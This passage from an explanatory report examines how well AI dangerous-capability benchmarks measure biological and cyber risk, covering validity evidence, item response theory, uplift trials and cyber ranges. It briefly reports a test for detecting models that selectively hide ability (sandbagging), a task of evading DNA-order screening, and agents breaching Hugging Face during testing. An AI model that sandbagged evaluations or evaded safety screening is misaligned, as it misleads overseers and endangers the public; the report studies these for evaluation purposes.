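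Of the articles, 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling, while 12.3% took all their tasks from data that happened to be available. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Reusing material from another test can also introduce a hidden bias. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

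About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of the articles, the phenomenon had several parts. A single average score can then hide a weakness in one part or, more worryingly for a dangerous capability, a strength.

Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers had no direct way to tell whether a small gap between two models was due to chance. Of all the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors intended.

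The review's exact percentages are uncertain, because when a second expert independently reviewed 46 of the articles, chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.524. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without formal peer review, which include many dangerous-capability evaluations and may be better or worse than the academic ones. Bean and colleagues do cite one dangerous-capability study, by Phuong and colleagues, as a model of clear definition and error analysis. Phuong and colleagues repeated trials and found that their best results came from answers the models rarely produced, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on a given attempt.

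### Whether tests of the same thing agree

If several tests measure one capability, they should rank models in much the same order. Such agreement is called convergent evidence. Tests of different capabilities should agree less, and finding that they do is called discriminant evidence. Two tests may agree only because they share a format, so psychologists look for both kinds of evidence by measuring several attributes with several methods.

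In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of evidence in 56 benchmarks, using results from 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias. After removing eight with saturated or format-sensitive results, they compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

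The capability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second. Reasoning tests correlated with each other, but often correlated just as strongly with tests of knowledge. The safety benchmarks did poorly on the first check. Correlations among tests of refusal, and among tests of bias, were often close to zero or negative. Because "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made.

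Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice tests, free-response tests with an exact answer, and free-response tests marked by an AI judge. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped the formats into only two categories, AI-judged and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted any extra agreement.

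The bias benchmark BBQ appears to measure reasoning rather than bias. One question asks which of two gym-goers, Maria or John, is strong, when the passage gives no way to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests.

Desai and colleagues left out agent tasks and uplift trials, so their results don't settle how well dangerous-capability evaluations agree. But a developer that cites three multiple-choice biology tests should be cautious about treating them as three separate confirmations. A better check would compare one of them with an agent task in biology and with a multiple-choice test in an unrelated field. If its scores agreed more closely with those on the other multiple-choice test than with those on the agent task, they would depend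 heavily on the format.

### Item response theory and factor models

A raw percentage treats every question alike. Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, instead estimates the test-taker's ability together with the properties of each question. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply that probability rises with ability near that point. If a model's ability is two units below the difficulty, it answers correctly about 12% of the time when a is 1, and about 2% of the time when a is 2.

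The formula also explains saturation. The information that a question provides about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%. A question that a model gets right 99% of the time, or wrong 99% of the time, provides about a twenty-fifth as much. Ability estimates stay on one scale even when models answer different questions, so a test maker can add harder questions and still compare new models with older ones.

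Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this version to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They could also look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones. In one experiment they told models to behave with maximum caution on only some of the questions. Their method caught at least 80% of these selective changes, but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. Catching a model that changed its behaviour evenly across all questions would require a different check, such as comparing its results with earlier ones. The experiment concerned compliance with harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence that the method would catch a model hiding its skill at biology.

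Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then used a factor model to see how many abilities lay behind the eight benchmarks. A factor model explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables, called factors. In the simplest case, with standardised scores:

score on test j = λⱼF + eⱼ

F is the test-taker's level on the factor, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly test j depends on it, and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If two tests share nothing except this factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. If the observed correlations differ from these products by more than chance would explain, the researcher adds another factor.

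One factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities. Three factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so averaging all eight scores would partly cancel out the trait the tests were measuring.

Naming a factor requires interpretation. Two benchmarks define the contextual-harm factor: a health benchmark and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Of the eight benchmarks, only these two are scored by a program that searches the answers for particular phrases. Given what Desai and colleagues found about formats, this shared scoring method may explain part of the factor.

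### Separating capability from size

A factor model fitted to AI test scores might also find a "general ability" that is mostly model size. Larger AI models tend to do better on nearly everything, so any collection of small and large models will show strong correlations among unrelated tests. Similarly, in a sample of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary and arithmetic, and a factor model might find a "general ability" that was mostly age.

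Kearns's University of Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), argues that earlier studies made this mistake when they fitted factor models to benchmark results, because the main factor largely stood in for model size. Another approach, from computer science, predicts performance from "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as they grow. It also extracts capabilities from benchmark scores, but it ignores measurement error and so fits the particular benchmarks too closely.

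Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Model size affects a few underlying capabilities, and these affect the scores, with an error term for each test. Two models of the same size can therefore have different capabilities, and two tests that measure different things can correlate because both depend on size. Kearns fitted the structured capabilities model to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It fitted better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant size-like factor disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

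This matters for threshold claims because the models near a threshold are often similar in size. A written biology test might correlate strongly with laboratory usefulness across models of very different sizes, yet fail to distinguish the three largest. Outsiders may struggle to apply Kearns's method to those three because it requires each model's size, which developers of closed models often keep secret.

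### When one safety score stands in for another

A developer choosing a model for an agent may look at a single safety score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one such score could replace another by running four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

The clearest failure was in R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right (precision) with the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527:

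F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.690

This program has no judgement, yet it outscored five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they could all tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing. Similarly, in a capability test, a model that labels every piece of code "vulnerable" will catch every flaw, so an evaluator should always calculate what a fixed answer would score.

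The benchmarks also ranked models differently. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful multistep task an agent completes, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models tested on the three main benchmarks. On R-Judge, it was the worst at recognising harmless actions as harmless. Wang and colleagues had expected some disagreement, because the benchmarks test different behaviours. But an agent can also score well on AgentHarm because it isn't capable of finishing the task, and a low completion score alone doesn't distinguish this from refusal.

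AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when the prompt is designed to get around their safety training. The correlation was 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. This is convergent evidence that both tests measure harmful compliance, though the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

### Keeping knowledge, refusal and harm apart

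*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for chemical and biological misuse tests, reports ability and willingness separately. It follows an attacker with no special expertise through three stages. The first measures what the model knows with multiple-choice questions, the second measures how well the deployed system resists repeated pressure, and the third measures how useful the system's answers would be to an attacker when it complies.

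Each measure is misleading by itself. A model may score high on knowledge but refuse harmful requests, so its knowledge score overstates what an ordinary user would get. A high refusal rate can understate it, because the few harmful answers the model does give may be very useful. Measuring how useful those answers are says little about the risk without also measuring how often the model gives them.

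Suppose model A complies with 5% of harmful requests and its answers rate 80 out of 100 for usefulness, while model B complies with 50% and its answers rate 30. If refusals count as zero, the average per request is 4 for A and 15 for B, so B looks more dangerous. But if someone steals both models and removes their refusals, A becomes more dangerous. Anyone who combines compliance and usefulness into a single score has to assume in advance which of these situations matters.

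Across 12 commercial models, the correlations among the three measures ranged from 0.326 to 0.557. Jin and colleagues treat this as evidence that the measures are distinct, but 12 models can't establish much. The 95% interval for the 0.557 correlation runs from roughly zero to 0.86. A stronger argument for distinctness is that adding a filter changes what users receive without changing the model's knowledge. Filters outside the model silently dropped replies at rates of up to 78.6%, and someone could easily mistake the missing replies for the model's own refusals.

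Jin and colleagues define "dangerous capability" as the ability of the available system to help an attacker, so their definition includes its safeguards. A developer setting a capability threshold would normally want to know what the model could do without safeguards. The knowledge measure in *FUSE* can inform that judgement, but its multiple-choice questions cover only part of the ability. *FUSE* scores are also better for ranking than for judging absolute risk, because the AI judge scored harmful answers 18.4 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale.

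### Whether a model has a capability at all

These statistical methods can show whether scores vary together, but they cannot by themselves establish that a model "has" a capability. Researchers disagree about what it would mean for a model to have one.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) defends Cronbach and Meehl's idea that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other things. He rejects Borsboom's requirement that the attribute exist and cause the scores, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to have "reasoning" as an inner attribute. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but not for abilities as broad as reasoning. He also thinks Kane's approach focuses so much on what people infer from a score that it leaves open what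 the score measures.

Freiesleben proposes that researchers write down the network before they write the test. To test reasoning, they could start from an established theory of human abilities, which connects reasoning to narrow tasks such as completing number sequences and predicts that it correlates with working memory. They would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results, and check whether the correlations matched the theory. If a model reasoned very well but had poor working memory, either the tests or the theory would be wrong.

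Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough to show that a test measures something. Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure would produce correlations anyway, so checking them is at least a necessary step. Even if no such structure exists, a good match with the theory still gives some justification for describing models in psychological terms. Borsboom also doubts that psychology's networks are rich enough to pin down what a term means. Freiesleben answers that this is easier with AI, because researchers can give the same model any number of tests, which they can't do with a person.

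The harder objection is that the theory describes human minds. Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may be different, but he would start with the human one because people read "reasoning" in its human sense. When results conflict with the theory, he would usually suspect the benchmark first. That is reasonable while benchmarks are poor, but it could protect a mistaken theory from the evidence against it.

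There is no established theory of dangerous capabilities to start from. It is also hard to name an ability that should be unrelated to helping a novice with virology, since larger models improve on almost everything. Researchers would have to account for model size, as Kearns does, or train copies of one model differently, as Borsboom's causal view suggests.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, make the less demanding proposal that evaluators state the theory of capability behind their scores. They argue that every score already depends on one. Taking an average means assuming that every question is equally informative. Using item response theory means assuming that harder questions reveal more about strong models. Other theories divide an ability into skills, and whoever uses them must decide whether a task requires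 all of the skills or any one is enough.

That choice matters a great deal for misuse tests. If an attack requires five skills and the model lacks one, it cannot carry out the attack alone, but it could still give decisive help to a person who has the missing skill or can buy a service that replaces it. An evaluator who multiplies the model's success rates on the five skills estimates the danger from a model acting alone, and may greatly underestimate the danger from one working with a person.

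Jo and Wilson also argue that AI systems break the assumption, made by most tests for people, that errors are random and cancel out over many questions. A model's errors often depend on wording, settings or the earlier conversation. If the same team writes every question in the same style, the resulting error can push the whole score in one direction, and adding questions won't remove it. They recommend varying the wording and treating versions of one question as a group.

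The researchers tried several theories on seven small open models. One model had the same accuracy on two sets of tasks but a lower estimated ability on the set with the easier questions. Estimates of "social reasoning" from the same answers rose markedly when the researchers added world knowledge as a separate skill, because they could then attribute some errors to missing knowledge.

Some researchers would reply that a benchmark is just an engineering tool, or that it only needs to predict results in the world. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but still want the assumptions stated, since people reuse scores for purposes the original authors never considered. For dangerous capabilities, the reply about prediction is stronger than Jo and Wilson allow. A score that reliably predicted the results of uplift trials would be useful whatever it measured, although it is difficult to show that a score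 does predict them.

### Few models, closely related

Methods from psychology usually rely on large groups of people whose abilities vary. AI researchers have far fewer models to test, and many of those models are related, because one developer may release several versions of a model and different developers train on much of the same text. Ten versions of one model provide less information than ten unrelated models.

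Small groups of models can produce convincing patterns by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless actions on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with the larger set, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer's models they left out.

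Item response theory has the same weakness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two groups and estimated each question's discrimination separately in each group. On AdvBench, the 25 questions that looked most discriminating in the first group kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second. Correcting the estimates by pulling extreme values towards typical ones raised this to 68%. The correction only partly solves the problem of small numbers, even with well over a hundred models. A developer comparing five models near a threshold could not fit the same statistical model reliably.

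Researchers can also account for similarities between models in the same family. Desai and colleagues resampled whole families of models to calculate their margins of error, and they got similar findings from models released before and after October 2024. This makes it less likely that their results come from one family or one period, but it does not show that a future model trained in a new way will follow the same pattern.

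Testing more models would still leave some doubt, because correlations across a group describe how its members differ, and a single model may have an unusual mixture of strengths. Burden adds that a test can be valid for one population but not for another. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read, but that wouldn't show that it has no intelligence. Similarly, a model that fails a test because of an odd answer format may still have the capability being tested.

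One option is to stop assuming that a general trait explains the scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin that says a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This definition can apply to one task at a time. An evaluator could test each step a novice might need help with and report the results separately, without claiming that they add up to "virology capability".

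The evaluator would need much more data, because results on one step could no longer support conclusions about another. An evaluator needs 59 independent attempts, all of them failures, to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time on a single step. Making that claim about five steps, with no more than a 5% chance of being wrong about any of them, takes about 90 attempts on each, or 450 in all, again with no successes. Those results would still not support conclusions about a sixth step that the evaluator had overlooked.

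## Whether test performance predicts real-world harm

A threat pathway describes who is acting, what harm they intend, and the stages they would have to get through to cause it. An evaluator can notice that a test leaves out a stage only after someone has described the pathway. A score usually comes from one or two stages, while the conclusion concerns the whole pathway, so Kane's extrapolation inference extends well beyond what was tested.

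### Threat pathways as definitions of the construct

"The ability to help a novice make a pathogen" is too vague to test until evaluators specify the steps involved. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a sequence that runs from information gathering and biological design, through procurement, synthesis and testing, to scaling up and possible release.

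The actor matters as much as the stages. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone actor mainly gains information and troubleshooting help but still lacks practical skill. An organised group can do more with the same information by pooling its members' skills, and an insider can bypass checks that would stop a stranger. A state programme already has experts, so it gains proportionally less, but a small improvement may matter more there. Each combination of actor and harm is a different construct, so a test that represents one well may be almost irrelevant to another.

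The table compares the stages with what the biology evaluations in this section cover.

| Stage | Written tests | Agent tasks | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Covered | Partly covered | Covered, since participants look up their own methods |
| Planning and design | Covered on paper | Covered for some computer-based tasks | Partly covered |
| Obtaining materials | Hardly covered | Covered in simulation only | Left out, since the organisers supply them |
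| Laboratory work | Troubleshooting questions only | Covered where a robot can do the work | Covered, with a harmless substitute |
| Testing and scaling up | Hardly covered | Left out | Small-scale checks only |
| Release | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Omitting a stage from a trial can bias the conclusion in either direction. A trial that supplies the materials overstates how far a novice would get alone, but it may also understate how much a model helps, because it doesn't test whether the model would help the novice obtain them.

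Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, built an agent benchmark with pathways in mind. One of their seven design principles is that tasks should match the steps of a risk chain, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the whole chain. The other principles ask test makers to:

- measure capabilities that could cause serious harm, without publishing hazardous details
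- give the model the tools an agent would have
- cover a range of skills
- score objectively, preferably with a program
- make the test quick enough to run on each new model
- specify exactly who the human comparison group was

The benchmark has three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting a DNA order past a supplier's safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these do not cover every step. Models did worst on the screening task, for which there is no published method. Three recent models refused that task every time, so the benchmark provides no evidence about whether they could do it.

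Liu and colleagues also checked the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code, and a person loaded the robot and passed error messages back to the model. All three experiments worked. The success rate was lower in simulation, perhaps because the model did not always check its own work there. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% (0.05^(1/3)), but the experiments did test a connection between a computer score and a physical result, which most benchmark authors do not do.

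### Three results from biology

The best-known result from a written test comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model, o3, scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own areas scored 22.1%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave that test and seven other sets of computer-based tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS describes.

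| Evidence | Who did the task | Comparison | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written virology test | A model alone | Virologists without AI | Exactly the right set of statements | 43.8% against 22.1% |
| Computer-based study | 57 novices, some with several models | Novices with internet only | Correct answers and working designs | Over 17% against about 5% |
| Laboratory trial, main result | 77 novices with models | 76 novices with internet only | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% |
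| Laboratory trial, later analysis | The same novices | The same comparison | Success at a typical single task | About 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The virology test's marking widens the gap between the model's score and the experts'. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. Suppose every question had five statements and errors were independent. Someone who judged 85% of the statements correctly would score 0.85⁵, or 44%, and someone who judged 74% correctly would score 22%. Under those assumptions, the model is clearly better than the experts at judging a statement, but not twice as good.

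Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but the interval they give (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 5% accuracy means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or about 18% accuracy. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5. This is still a large gain, but 4.16 is not directly comparable with the laboratory trial's 1.4, which is a ratio of success rates.

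On the virology test, novices assisted by a model scored 27.7%, slightly above the experts' 22.2%, while novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. Random guessing would get a five-statement question right about 3% of the time, so unassisted novices did little better than chance. The written results come from only ten participants, all from non-scientific backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without models. Most of the other 47 participants each did one programming or agent task.

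In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a short statement of each goal, but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Only four people with models and five without completed all three. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

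The trial had little power to find a moderate effect because so few people succeeded. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five laboratory tasks. They estimated a gain of 1.42 for a hypothetical further task of the same kind, with an 85.5% probability that AI assistance helps with such a task. A gain of 1.42 would compound to 2.9 over a sequence of three tasks if it applied independently to each, but their statistical model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Participants with AI models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

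Whether these results are reassuring depends on how large an effect someone wants to exclude. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, plan for at least 95% power to detect it, and claim safety only if the evidence excludes it. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold increase, which Hong and colleagues' interval excludes. But the trial was too small to detect a doubling, so a regulator worried about an increase of that size would learn much less from the same data.

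### Why all three can be true

Novices may fail to use much of the information a model can provide. Experts wrote the virology questions in technical language and described each problem clearly. A novice with a failed experiment has to notice what went wrong, decide which details matter and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the gap, and their records fit it. Participants with models first requested DNA-assembly materials sooner than those without, but the materials they requested were no more likely to be correct, because the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and reagents.

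A person can do well on a written test by copying a model's answers, but laboratory work takes more than copying. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who had access to them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%. Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift trial to test the model alone, as well as people with and without AI, because otherwise a gain that comes from passing on the model's answers can look like a gain in the person's ability.

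In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices assisted by models failed to outperform the internet-only group on just one task set, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for those tasks, so models may help novices mostly by finding and summarising sources, which matters less when the right source is provided. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

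Even perfect advice on one stage of physical work can raise overall success only so far, because people can still fail at the other stages. In Hong and colleagues' internet-only group, 55.3% succeeded at growing cells. If a model had raised that to 100%, and the additional people had done as well as the others at the remaining tasks, the share completing the sequence would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, a factor of 1.8 (1 / 0.553). A high score on written questions about growing cells therefore could not predict a larger increase unless the model also helped with the harder tasks.

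Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. Two-fifths of the participants given models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help diagnose a failed experiment. However, people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial measured what these users could do with the models, so people more skilled with AI might have got more from them.

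### How far results from 2025 apply now

Positive results stay informative longer than null results. If a 2025 model helped novices, a more capable successor will probably help them at least as much, provided it answers the same questions. But a finding that a model helped little or not at all becomes less informative with each new model.

The gap between the trial's models and current ones matters most for the tasks on which the older models failed. Wrong DNA sequences were a common problem in Hong and colleagues' trial. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, which could check its work with software, had a perfect score of 1 on Liu and colleagues' fragment-design task, while human experts averaged 0.33. The tasks are not identical, but a novice with a current agent would probably end up with fewer wrong sequences. The agent would help less directly with practical skills such as keeping cells free of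 contamination.

Models that do well on written tests are also much easier to obtain than they used to be. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Beam scored 52% on the virology test's 107 text-only questions, where experts scored 21.1%. Beam's score is only roughly comparable with the 43.8% from 2025, which is for a different version of the test.

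Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not represent the worst case for the most advanced models, because users will become more skilled and developers will build better tools around the models. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that people have overstated the barrier of practical know-how. However, the trial's models ran without the safety filters that an ordinary user would face. This set-up suits estimates of capability, but it makes the result a poor estimate of what the public could do with the released products.

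One solution is to predict new trial results from benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression of the form:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the uplift (assisted performance divided by unassisted performance), each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier trials. A developer could then run the cheap benchmarks on a new model and save human trials for spot checks or for following up on worrying forecasts. But a regression with ten benchmarks needs many more than ten comparable trials, and very few exist. Its forecasts would be least reliable for models that score outside the range of earlier ones, as new frontier models often do.

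A METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean. A separate trial for each release seems impractical, since four new frontier models appeared while this trial was under way. The post limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it still hosts. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model such as Beam if the next trial gives a worrying result.

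### The Beam trial

Reflection AI ran an uplift trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without scientific degrees had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. They did not know which model they had. A specialist marked each plan against 14 weighted indicators, and part of the score depended on how far the plan progressed through the stages.

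Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was small, covered a single pathogen and involved no laboratory work. It concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

The design cannot support that conclusion because nobody worked without a model, so the trial had no baseline for measuring uplift. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 does suit Reflection AI's narrower aim of finding out whether Beam adds to the risk from models already available. But if both models helped equally, the comparison would show no difference, however large the help.

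The trial was also too small to compare the two models reliably. Suppose 10% of people like these would score above zero with Beam. With ten people in each group, a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 78% would score above zero with Kimi K3. If 50% would, the test would miss the difference about 70% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would require about 200 people in each group.

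The individual results also don't show that success is rare. The 95% interval for the true rate extends to about 45% with one success in ten and to about 56% with two. The difference between one success and two could easily be due to chance, so even Reflection AI's more cautious claim of "a slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam has little support.

The user who scored 56 deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets. If people without any model would all have scored zero, which is plausible for this group, the model may have helped this user do something they could not otherwise have done. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such a case as a warning sign because the uplift ratio is infinite when the unassisted score is zero. Equally, this person may have had unusual knowledge, or the plan might have failed in a laboratory. Reflection AI could investigate by reading the transcript,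 having a second specialist mark the plan and giving the same exercise to people without a model.

The result does support a more modest claim, that Beam's written score was a poor guide to what novices achieved with it, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. Beam scored 61% on written questions about human pathogens, where the reference score for experts was 31%. Yet after five hours, most participants had failed to produce a plan that earned any marks, whichever of the two models they used.

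### Attacks on computer networks

The criterion is easier to observe in cybersecurity, because researchers can legally attack a copy of a company's network. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network, or cyber range, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In one round of tests, a model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In a later round, the figure was 6 of 10.

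Testing the whole sequence reveals improvements that would barely show in tests of separate steps. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the chance of completing the attack, from 30% to 60%.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that the underlying completion rate doubled. The 95% intervals run from about 7% to 65% for the earlier result and from 26% to 88% for the later one, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37. But three complete attacks prove that a model can carry out the attack under those conditions. No trial covers a biological pathway from beginning to end, so comparable proof doesn't exist for one.

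The range leaves out active defenders, the people who would notice an intrusion and respond to it. If defenders had a 1% chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, a model that now succeeds 60% of the time would succeed about 43% of the time. With a 5% chance at each step, it would succeed about 12% of the time. The range does not measure how likely defenders are to stop an attack, so its results do not give a success rate against a well-defended company.

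The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing in July 2026 partly fills this gap, because the agents had to get past a real company's defences. That makes it hard to dismiss results from cyber ranges as possible only in simulation. But a success rate can't be estimated from a single incident, and this one involved hundreds of agents with reduced safeguards. Breaking into a company's systems is also several stages short of the most severe harms, such as shutting down essential services.

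Many cyber evaluations resemble real attacks less closely than a full cyber range does. Reflection AI tested Beam on 50 challenges that required it to recover a hidden piece of text while working alone in an isolated environment. Forty tested single skills, and ten were longer attacks. Reflection AI calls the longer ones a meaningful proxy for "cyber-offensive uplift". They may well be a good test of what Beam can do alone, but measuring uplift would require comparing how people perform on the same tasks with and without Beam.

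### When sound inferences do not combine

A developer can respond to gaps like these by collecting several studies, each covering part of the pathway. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this may fail even when every study is sound. He writes the problem as:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means C₁ followed by C₂. "Warr" means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for the intended use. The formula means that good evidence for each inference does not guarantee good evidence for the combination, because the conclusion of C₁ may not be the starting point that C₂ needs.

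Reynolds looks for such breaks by comparing the end of one inference with the beginning of the next in five respects: the object under study, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Suppose a developer in late 2026 argues from the virology test, through Hong and colleagues' trial, to the risk from a new model. The object changes from a model to a person using several models. The population changes from a set of questions to a group of mostly undergraduate volunteers. The conditions change from a test with clearly described problems to a laboratory where problems aren't clearly described. The outcome changes from a correct answer to a working product. The period changes because the test and trial both concern models from 2025, while the developer's conclusion is about a later one.

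The trial is more direct evidence than the written virology test about whether models help novices in a laboratory. It is also separate evidence, not an extension of the test, because none of its results depend on the test score. Reynolds distinguishes between evidence that forms a chain, evidence that converges on the same claim, and evidence that makes an earlier study unnecessary for a particular purpose. The trial makes the virology test largely unnecessary for supporting the claim that mid-2025 models helped novices finish laboratory work. Only trials of several models with different written scores could connect test scores to laboratory results.

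In the earlier example of the model that scored 35%, the reviewer gave each inference a probability and multiplied them. The product is meaningful only if all the probabilities concern the same model, users and conditions. A trial that raised the extrapolation probability from 0.4 to 0.8 for an older model would not automatically justify using 0.8 for a new one.

The same difficulty limits what evaluators can learn from a benchmark that tests the steps of a chain one at a time. Suppose a model succeeds at each of three steps 80% of the time. If successes are independent, it completes all three about 51% of the time. Otherwise, the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how the failures overlap. Even that range assumes that each step starts from what the model produced in the step before. If the test maker supplies clean inputs for every step, the test misses errors that would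 have carried over from one step to the next.

Averages can also discard information needed to infer real-world harm. Two models might both score 50% across ten steps, one by succeeding half the time at every step and the other by always succeeding at five steps and always failing at the rest. A person who could do the five steps the second model fails would find it far more useful than the first. If a developer publishes only the average, nobody else can tell these cases apart.

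Reynolds accepts that Kane's approach already requires people to support assumptions like these, but he thinks an explicit check is useful because different organisations produce the evidence and someone else combines it later. The check could become an excuse to reject every argument, since no two studies match perfectly. It matters which way a mismatch pushes the conclusion. A low success rate is more reassuring if the trial supplied materials, because that makes the task easier than it would be for a real attacker, and less reassuring if the trial used older models.

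### What proxies can bound

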